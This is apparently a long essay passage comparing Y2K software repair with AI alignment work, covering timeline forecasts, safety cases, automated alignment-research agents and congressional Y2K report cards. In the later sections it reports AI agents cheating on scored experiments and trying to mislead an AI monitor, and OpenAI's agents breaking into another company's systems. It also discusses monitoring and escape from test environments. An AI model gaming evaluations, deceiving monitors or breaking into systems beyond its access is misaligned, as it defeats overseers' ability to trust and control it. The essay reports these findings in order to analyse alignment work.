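Progress looks faster in other OpenAI figures. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that since March the share of research tasks the company's agents completed had risen from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

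These figures also suggest a 50% horizon on real work of two to three hours. That is perhaps a sixth of the 16 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, a much smaller gap than Naam finds at 80%. Much of his gap therefore seems to be about reliability, because on real work agents sometimes finish long tasks and often fail short ones. Whether that is reassuring depends on the danger. A company cannot hand its research to a system that fails unnoticed half the time, but a system trying to break into a computer network may only need to succeed once.

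### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. By January 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had median dates well after 2027, but they moved the dates earlier three times over the following months.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
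|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. The other milestone, which is harder to reach, comes when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

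*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. New models had done well, and METR's new task set showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the estimated date about six months earlier, even without any further improvement in the models.

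By August the group had become less willing to rely on time horizons, because it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. It now preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

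This method has a clearer target, but its starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, while Anthropic employees had given an average answer of 4 in a survey. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

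Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. In April the group had judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August 70% to 90% as fast. But on METR's numbers, the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The group's extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The group published them in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors.

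Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

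The report did not persuade everyone to expect 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are a few years away.

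Measured progress has surprised careful forecasters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, one of them recalls guessing a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. A month later, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, up from a previous best of about 5.

Broader surveys have given later dates, partly because they ask about harder milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the expert panel's median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2050. That answer assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely, so the implied chance by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's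 report on Anthropic. The wording of the question also affected the date on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters in July 2026 expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" four years later, in October 2032.

### A calendar, a measured relation and a forecast

Y2K's date came from the calendar, so programmers could disagree about how many systems would fail, but not about how long they had left.

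The date a carbon budget runs out depends on how much people emit. But governments have agreed on warming limits, and scientists can use TCRE, the ratio of warming to cumulative emissions, to calculate how far a change in emissions moves the date.

The AI date also depends on what developers do. The AI Futures forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, much as "years left" for the climate assumes constant emissions. If developers slowed down enough to double the doubling time, the 440 days in the example would become 880. But AI has no agreed limit and no equivalent of TCRE. A forecaster may revise the date after learning more about the models, the tests, the threshold or the developers' plans, and readers cannot tell from the new median alone which of these prompted the revision.

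### What an AI budget would need

The limit would be the hardest part to supply. It is the level of capability that marks the capability deadline, and it would have to be on a scale that outsiders could check. Companies set thresholds for other purposes. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from METR's report that they had. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

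A budget would also need a reliable measure of how far AI has already come, one that covers unreleased models and messy work as well as tidy tests. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. Perplexity might work as a measure of progress, but people would still have to decide what level to treat as the limit.

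The estimate also needs a way to convert what developers do into what AI can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, seems at first to offer one. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the trend since 2023. Raising the time horizon from 16 hours to a working month would then take 17 points, or between fourteen and fifteen months at that rate.

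The rule of thumb only converts one kind of test score into another, so its resemblance to a carbon budget is limited. A counterpart to TCRE would have to measure how much capability a given amount of computing power or research effort produces, and that ratio would have to stay steady. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that it does not. Progress there roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, apparently because AI was helping with the research. The climate equivalent would be a TCRE that rose with every tonne people emitted. To calculate a budget, researchers would then have to measure this feedback as well, which is what the AI Futures group and its critics disagree about most.

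There are good reasons to distrust any single year given for dangerous AI capability, because the danger may not arrive at a single moment. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, lists milestones that people confuse when they talk about timelines, including the automation of AI research, a visible takeover and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. He expects the loss of control to be gradual. A model might also be able to do irreversible damage through computer networks years before it could do so in other ways, and how much damage people can undo depends partly on their own defences. Alignment can still be described as a race, because the work could come too late for one danger after another, and thezvi himself finds it useful to speak of a point of no return. Forecasters can name a specific danger and spread the probability over many years, as the AI Futures group already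 does for its own milestones. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

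## How Y2K software was repaired, and whether alignment work can be organised the same way

Most Y2K repair was routine programming on an enormous scale. An organisation had to find the dates in its software, correct the calculations that would go wrong and check that the corrections had not broken anything else. The US General Accounting Office's guide for federal agencies, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), calls the problem "massive and complex" but not technically challenging. Alignment is technically challenging, so it matters which parts of the Y2K effort worked only because the repair was easy.

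### The five phases

GAO divided a repair programme into five phases:

1. *Awareness:* managers learn what the fault could do to the organisation, and top executives back the work and appoint someone to run it.
2. *Assessment:* staff list every system, work out which services depend on it and decide what to repair first.
3. *Renovation:* programmers convert, replace or retire the systems they have chosen.
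4. *Validation:* testers check each repaired system, first by itself and then together with the others.
5. *Implementation:* staff put the repaired systems into daily use, sometimes with the old ones still running beside them.

GAO wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998, because it thought they might need more than a year for testing. It expected testing to take over half of the budget. Testers had to check each repaired program and its data exchanges with many other programs. GAO wanted the last round of tests, which used real operational data, to end by the autumn of 1999. It estimated that formal testing finds 80% to 90% of software errors and that the rest turn up in daily use, so agencies needed some spare months to correct them. Half of the 24 main departments and agencies had not even finished assessment by the end of August 1997.

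GAO also assumed that agencies might not have time to repair everything. They had to repair or replace their mission-critical systems, which they needed to do their main job. They should repair systems that supported other important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. Agencies then ranked the systems by how much harm a failure would do and how soon it was likely to happen. Some would fail before 2000 because they handled future dates. A system that issued one-year insurance policies, for example, had to be repaired by the start of 1999.

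Agencies needed contingency plans, such as doing the work by hand, for critical systems that might not be ready. Some software could not be repaired because nobody could find its source code, the text that programmers edit. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls speaking to 60 IT directors from one large British group. None was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Typically, programmers had made undocumented corrections in their private copies and had since left.

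### Three repairs for one record

Suppose a bank's record holds a customer's date of birth, 12 March 1931, and the date her loan falls due, 1 June 2004. The record stores them as 310312 and 040601, using two digits each for the year, month and day. In 1999, a program calculating how many years the loan has left subtracts 99 from 04 and gets minus 95.

Programmers using *date expansion* change the record to 19310312 and 20040601. Thomas considers this the best repair, because nobody can misread the dates and the software stays easy to maintain, but it was costly. Each date is two characters longer, which moves everything after it in the record. Any program that looks for the loan amount in its old position will read the wrong characters. The bank has to change its programs, its stored data and its exchanges with other companies together, or write "bridges", small programs that convert dates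 passing between repaired and unrepaired systems. Expansion fails if somebody misses one of the connections between these systems.

*Windowing* leaves the record alone and changes how the program reads it. In Thomas's example, the program takes the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and the years 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The loan is then due in 2004 and the customer was born in 1931, both correct. Windowing was cheaper than expansion and simpler to test, but it needed many small changes in different places, and programmers could easily overlook one. Connected systems also had to use the same window. If the bank divides the centuries at 20 and its insurer divides them at 30, a policy with the end year "25" expires in 1925 for the bank and in 2025 for the insurer.

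The window also runs out, and some records already contain dates outside it. A 25-year mortgage that began in 1996 ends in 2021, which this program reads as 1921. It reads a customer's birth year of 1915 as 2015. Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves forward with the calendar, but it loses old dates as it gains new ones. By 2015, a window that reaches 80 years back and 19 years ahead covers 1935 to 2034, so a customer born in 1931 is recorded as born in 2031. Thomas says nobody knows how many systems still have a window that will run out.

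The bank could instead choose *replacement* and move the record to a new system that stores four-digit years. This removes the fault along with the old code, but new software has its own errors. According to Thomas, suppliers and consultants often recommended replacement because it was more profitable for them, and most customers could not resist adding new features. Projects overran, and teams cut testing short when they reached the end of 1999. The failures that followed rarely became known as Y2K failures.

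### What counted as finished

In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published a definition of Y2K compliance called PD2000-1. Thomas lists its four rules, which amount to the following:

1. The system keeps working whatever the current date is.
2. Functions that use dates behave consistently before, during and after 2000.
3. Every date that a system stores or passes on either includes its century or comes with an unambiguous rule for working it out.
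4. The system treats 2000 as a leap year.

The fourth rule covers a separate mistake, about leap years. Years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who thought every fourth year was a leap year got 2000 right by luck. Some who knew the rule about 100 but forgot the one about 400 got it wrong.

PD2000-1 does not prescribe a repair method. Windowing satisfies its third rule, although a fixed window will eventually violate the second. Because the rules describe how a finished system behaves, a customer could put them in a contract and test whether the supplier had met them. Contracts and audit standards increasingly referred to them. Making every system comply was still most of the work, but organisations could agree on what they were checking.

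Alignment has no standard like the one for Y2K repair. The aim is a system that does what its developers and users intend, but the two groups may want different things, and often neither has thought about the situation the system meets. There is also no agreed failure rate below which a system counts as reliable.

The closest thing alignment work has to a definition of finished is a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give a similar definition but require only that the system be "acceptably safe". They take the idea from industries where failures can kill people. A developer might argue, for example, that a model cannot get out of its test environment and that monitors would detect any attempt.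 The developer would then have to support each claim with evidence, and someone would still have to decide whether that evidence was good enough. With PD2000-1, much of that judgement went into writing the rules, before anyone applied them.

OpenAI moved towards safety cases in the autumn of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines that OpenAI proposed on 29 September. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their training tasks, strengthen the closed environments in which models train, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what the models did. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as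 those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

These are sensible precautions for training, but a developer could follow all of them and still not know whether the resulting model was aligned. OpenAI did not wait for a finished standard. It restarted reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, two days after making the proposal, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh adds that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

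In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before its public release. These stages look a little like GAO's phases, and OpenAI also has something like the contingency plans GAO advised. It says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on keeping models in closed environments without internet access.

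OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so the reviews can delay a release. But the company writes the requirements, gathers the evidence and makes the decision, with oversight from its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board. A company arguing that its own product is safe has a reason to look for evidence that it is. In Y2K repair, PD2000-1 gave customers a test that did not depend on the supplier's opinion.

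### Dividing the work

Y2K repair was easy to divide among teams. GAO advised agencies to form a separate team for each business area and major system, and these teams mainly had to coordinate where their systems exchanged data, so adding people helped. For the work on General Motors in Europe alone, the consultancy Deloitte rented an aircraft hangar for its staff.

Alignment researchers also have plenty of work to share out. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study, that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and they built AI agents to do some of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then tried the approach on ten separate kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking, leaking private information, obeying disguised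 harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open-weight model. The agents worked as follows:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research, looked at what the other agents had tried and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it saw any results.
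3. An AI monitor checked the code. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any data from the tests.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result before their next attempts.

A team continued for up to 48 hours, or until it stopped improving. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

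**Share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)**

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

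The agents found methods that worked for each of the ten failures, and the top method for each also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In its summary, Anthropic says the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. At least on these problems, ten teams could make progress without waiting for one another.

Putting the ten repairs into one model is harder. A bank's payroll program and mortgage program are separate, so a correction to one usually doesn't affect the other. Training a model changes the same network that produces all its other behaviour, so a fix for one failure can make another worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when only irrelevant details change, but can also reinforce its existing bad tendencies. When they moved to a model closer to a commercial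 product, they had the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

The assessment phase is even harder to copy. An organisation could eventually list all its computers. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, but people knew what to look for in each one. Nobody can list all the ways a future model might fail. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so the agents have nothing to improve on. GAO's ranking is also less reassuring without a full inventory, because the most dangerous failure may be missing from the list.

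Another problem is that some parts of alignment research have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks in the field are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Even if no agent were trying to sabotage the research, agents could produce convincing results with critical errors that neither they nor the human researchers notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was aligned. More teams would not necessarily help, because they might all make the same mistake.

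### Testing the future in advance

When Chrysler set its plant's clocks forward, the security system and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. In mid-1998, Thomas writes, a Swedish nuclear utility set the clocks in a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 and expected them to run normally. The computers could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Testers at the Millennium Dome in London set the clock to five minutes before midnight, and so many error messages appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

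Tests also showed people what they could leave alone. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates in some way. About 4% of those 83, or roughly three controllers, would have gone wrong in 2000. Kraft could not have known which three without testing, and it treated all the controllers as mission-critical because a faulty one could leave food undercooked.

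Testing a working system by moving its clock could corrupt its records, so GAO recommended separate test facilities with copies of the data. The tests could also miss faults that depended on what a machine was doing at midnight. Thomas explains that certain PCs would reset their date to 1 April 1980 if a time-critical task had temporarily stopped the clock from updating when the century changed. A PC that was idle during the test could therefore pass and still fail in real use. Still, the test was about as good as a preview can be, because it used the same machine, software and date as the real event.

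Alignment researchers have no such preview, but they can check whether a method still works on a somewhat stronger model. Chen and colleagues applied their agents' best methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvements held up. They also used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The model trained on the best set scored 65% on the researchers' measure of alignment, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%.

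That is an impressive result for 60 hours, but the two Claude models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than eight weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The 65% also needs to be read with care. It comes from Petri, an automated audit that simulates situations in which a model might misbehave. Chen and colleagues kept Petri back as a final test in their main experiment, but here the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself. They warn that the result covers only the ten failures and does not apply directly to alignment as a whole.

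When the agents worked towards a single benchmark for a failure, their methods did not generalise. Using several benchmarks fixed this for the failures in the study, but nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which now produces much of the growth in capability. A repair that works for today's models but not for stronger ones would be like windowing, except that a programmer who chose the years 1920 to 2019 knew when the window would end.

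A model may also behave differently in use than under test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited internal use of a model revealed failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed.

### What better tools did to the cost

According to Thomas, experts estimated in 1996 that Y2K repairs would cost $1 to $2 for each line of business mainframe code. They expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as skilled programmers became scarce. Instead it gradually fell to a few pennies, because automated tools became very accurate at finding and correcting the faults. At three cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line program would cost about $9,000, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 at the 1996 estimate. Organisations that had started late were able to catch up.

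Thomas cites no source for these prices, and he led Deloitte's international Y2K business, so he was close to the market but not neutral. The prices may also leave out much of the testing, which GAO expected to be the larger part of the bill. Tools helped so much because the fault took a limited number of forms, programmers had already worked out the repairs, and the same scanner could search many companies' code.

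AI agents might lower the cost of alignment research in a similar way. In the study of ten failures, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. A team of five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost just under $1,000, not counting the processors they used to train the models. One proposal from a human researcher who used the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

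The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of those failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's general abilities. The averages can also mislead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six human proposals closed 20%, but Anthropic says that the best automated method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues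 see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them.

The agents also depended heavily on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique, in which developers train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though a single run is weak evidence. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no noticeable difference. Y2K tools similarly applied known repairs quickly and cheaply to a fault that people already understood. The agents went further by adapting and combining methods, but the study does not show that they could work out how to fix a failure nobody has characterised.

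Unlike Y2K scanners, which could miss a date but would not try to hide the mistake, AI agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score through random variation. Others copied the format of the tests into their training data, and eight tried to mislead the monitor about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods reported as best involved cheating. The agents were easier to catch because they often revealed their intentions in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not do so. If people have to check more of the work themselves, the cost rises again. At $150 an hour, it would not take many hours of checking to exceed the cost of running the agents.

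The low cost also depends on quick experiments. Testing a method took only half an hour of training, so a team could try well over a hundred. A failure that appears only when a model works alone for days would take many long runs to study. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Patching software before attackers find the flaws

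Another AI problem, the discovery of security flaws, seems closer to Y2K. In April, the technology writer Anil Dash argued in *Y2K 2.0* (2026) that AI models had become so good at finding these flaws that organisations everywhere would have to update their software at once. The models had already found flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in software considered very secure. Dash notes that, unlike with Y2K, nobody knows which systems have the fault or when the deadline falls.

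He probably makes too much of the first difference. Y2K teams did not know which systems were faulty either, so they needed an assessment phase, and Kraft tested hundreds of controllers that turned out to have no fault. But they knew what kind of fault they were looking for. Security flaws take many forms, and Dash expects attackers to combine several of them in ways that people would not think of.

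The missing date is a bigger problem for his comparison, because patching has no common deadline. Each flaw has its own deadline, which is the moment an attacker finds it. Patching also has no equivalent of PD2000-1 that would let an organisation declare its software finished. A program with no known flaws may have unknown ones, and its next update may add more, so patching is more like endless maintenance than a project with a completion date.

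Dividing the work is easier. Each organisation can patch its own systems, and much of the world's software uses the same shared code, so one correction can protect many users. Y2K suppliers helped their customers in the same way. But Dash expects that millions of devices will never get their updates. He also says the volunteers who maintain much of the shared code are already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written contributions, which they have to search for the real security fixes.

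Defenders do have a partial version of the clock test. Dash reports that Anthropic was letting Google, Microsoft and Apple try its new tools on their own products before a wider release. If attackers will have similar tools months later, early access shows defenders what is coming while they can still act. This works only if the developers with the best tools are willing to share them with defenders first, and Dash doubts that most of Anthropic's competitors would. A search that finds nothing also gives less assurance than a successful clock test, because a stronger model may find something next year.

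An AI model that finds a flaw cheaply for a system's owner can find it just as cheaply for a thief. GAO's inventory, ranking of systems and contingency plans would still be useful to an organisation facing this problem, but the falling price per line would not help it as much as it helped Y2K repair teams.

This patching would not make an AI model aligned, but it could postpone the capability deadline. If power grid operators and banks repaired their most important systems first, a model might need to be more capable before it could do irreversible damage.

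## Predicting from progress so far whether the work will finish in time

A Y2K team that had listed its systems could count how many were ready and estimate when it would finish the rest. The US government published such counts from 1997, and the estimates Congress based on them were far too pessimistic. Predicting when alignment work will finish in the same way is even harder, because nobody has a complete list of the work.

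The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, collected the figures every three months from 24 large departments and agencies. The main figure was the share of mission-critical systems that were ready for 2000. Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, used that share to grade the agencies and project when they would finish.

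### Horn's report cards

Horn first graded the 24 agencies in July 1996. An agency could do well just by having a plan, a cost estimate and someone in charge, but only four got an A. In September 1997, he told the House that plans were no longer enough and that he now expected repairs (Horn, 1997, *The Year 2000 Problem*). The Agency for International Development fell from an A to an F. It had been counting on a new computer system, which turned out to have the same date fault as the old one.

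By September 1998 the most important criterion in Horn's report cards was whether an agency would meet the government's own March 1999 target, according to Government Executive (1998). Horn gave extra credit for work such as contingency planning and took points off agencies that relied heavily on replacing systems, because he doubted the new systems would arrive on time. GAO's auditors helped with the analysis. The subcommittee's Democratic staff took no part in the report cards, which graded a Democratic administration.

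In December 1997, Horn estimated when each agency would finish if it kept to its current pace. The departments of Energy and Labor would finish in 2019, Defense in 2012, Transportation in 2010 and the Treasury in 2004. In March 1998, he projected that 63% of the government's mission-critical systems would be ready by the deadline.

Accounts differ on which deadline Horn meant. Government Executive later took the estimates on that card to be for March 1999. But Horn's statement, reprinted in the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998), gives the date as 1 January 2000. The committee also projected that 40% of the Treasury's systems would not be ready on that day, which fits the 60% for the Treasury on Horn's card. The 63% was therefore probably for the end of 1999. Horn's next figure, 62%, was almost the same but was for March 1999, a deadline nine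 months earlier.

The table shows Horn's overall grades and the projections alongside the figures that agencies reported. GAO later compiled the percentages up to March 1999. Each report card came out some weeks after the date shown.

| Agencies' figures from | Systems ready | Systems on the list | Overall grade | Projection at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | 7,649 | – | – |
| August 1997 | 19% | 8,562 | – | – |
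| November 1997 | 27% | 8,589 | – | Slowest departments finish in 2019 |
| February 1998 | 35% | 7,850 | D− | 63% by 1 January 2000 |
| May 1998 | 40% | 7,336 | F | 62% by March 1999 |
| August 1998 | 50% | About 7,300 | D | 66% by March 1999 |
| November 1998 | 61% | – | D | Just over two-thirds by March 1999 |
| February 1999 | 79% | 6,399 | C+ | 20 of 24 agencies finish by the end of 1999 |
| March 1999 | 92% | – | – | – |
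| May 1999 | 93% | 6,190 | B− | – |
| August 1999 | 95% | – | B− | – |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | 6,175 | – | – |

Horn's figure in June 1999 was 94%, one percentage point above OMB's. His last report card before the new year gave the government a B-plus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ready for Y2K, Lawmaker Says*.

Three projections put the share of federal systems ready by March 1999 at between 62% and about 68%, but the actual figure was 92%. In November 1998, only four months before the deadline, Government Executive reported Horn's estimate that nearly a third of systems would miss it. By mid-December 1999, only eight systems were unfinished, six at Defense and two at Justice. Energy and Labor had finished almost twenty years earlier than projected.

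The estimates for single agencies were even less stable. Labor's projected share rose from 26% on the March 1998 card to 74% on the June card, although the June figure was probably for an earlier deadline. Horn's forecast was more accurate in February 1999, when most of the work was already done. Nextgov's *Horn reports feds make headway on Y2K* (1999) gives his forecast that 11 agencies would meet the March target and 20 would finish by the end of the year. Thirteen met the target, and 22 had finished by mid-December.

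### Why the straight line failed

The share of ready systems rose from 21% in May 1997 to 50% in August 1998, or 29 points in 15 months. At that pace, the remaining 50 points would have taken another 26 months, until October 2000. Dating the 50% from September, when OMB published it, moves the projected finish to around the end of 2000. In the autumn of 1998, someone reading these figures could reasonably have concluded that the government would be at least nine months late.

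One problem was that a system under repair counted as complete only after the agency had corrected it, tested it and put it back into use. Suppose an agency works on ten systems at once and finishes them all in the twentieth month. It reports 0% complete for nineteen months and then 100%. Many agencies had a milder version of this problem. In May 1998 they had corrected 55% of the systems they were repairing but had put only 27% back into use, according to OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998).

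Agencies completed those half-finished systems at about the same time the following winter. Between November 1998 and February 1999, the share corrected rose only from 90% to 96%, but the share tested rose from 60% to 87% and the share back in use from 52% to 76%. OMB and the agencies' information officers had planned for something like this in their January 1998 schedule, which called for agencies to finish corrections in September, testing in January 1999 and installation in March.

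Effort increased too. Agencies' estimate of their Y2K spending tripled from $2.8 billion in mid-1997 to $8.38 billion in December 1999. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) credits emergency funding from Congress, returning retirees, and automated tools, which also reduced the cost per line of code. A presidential council oversaw the work from March 1998, and its chairman, John Koskinen, joined the monthly Y2K briefings at the departments furthest behind.

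Horn's projections may have proved wrong partly because they pushed agencies to work faster. He said that Congress could "goad and prod" the executive branch, and a bad grade was one way to do it. The Department of Energy said the report cards got the attention of its senior managers, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). But in Route Fifty's *Flyzik to Horn* (1998), the Treasury's chief information officer says that agencies were already concentrating on the repairs and that more bad grades would not sharpen their focus. Progress sped up later in 1998, but the extra money and Koskinen's council arrived the same year, so the timing cannot show how much the grades contributed.

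Horn did usually say what would happen "at the current rate", just as a carbon budget's "years left" assumes level emissions. He was warning about what would happen if agencies did not speed up, and they did. Readers who took the projection as a forecast were also assuming that agencies would keep to the same pace.

A straight-line forecast could also be too optimistic. Between mid-February and the end of March 1999, the share rose by 13 points in under seven weeks. At that rate, agencies would have finished in late April. Instead they spent the rest of the year on the last 8%. They gained about one point in the quarter to August, and Horn said progress had slowed to "a snail's pace".

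The agencies' own schedules were more accurate than either line. In May 1998, seven departments told OMB that some of their systems were behind schedule or would miss the March 1999 target. Six of the seven missed it, as did five agencies that had given no warning. The schedules were too optimistic, but they implied a result not far below 100%, which was closer to the actual 92% than Horn's 62% was. Agencies could make these schedules because they knew which systems needed repair and which steps remained for each.

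An optimistic prediction could also be right without being well founded. Sally Katzen, a senior OMB official, told Horn's subcommittee in July 1997 that Y2K would be "a non-event". GAO's witness at the same hearing said agencies did not have time to complete all the necessary repairs. Katzen predicted the result more accurately, but her cost estimate was a third of what agencies eventually needed. If Congress had funded only her estimate, the result might have been different.

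### Whether the figures flattered the agencies

An agency could raise its completion percentage without repairing anything, by removing unfinished systems from the list. The Defense Department listed 3,695 mission-critical systems in August 1997 and 2,915 six months later. Government Executive reported that the department had reclassified the other 780, and one of Horn's aides called such changes "a bit suspicious".

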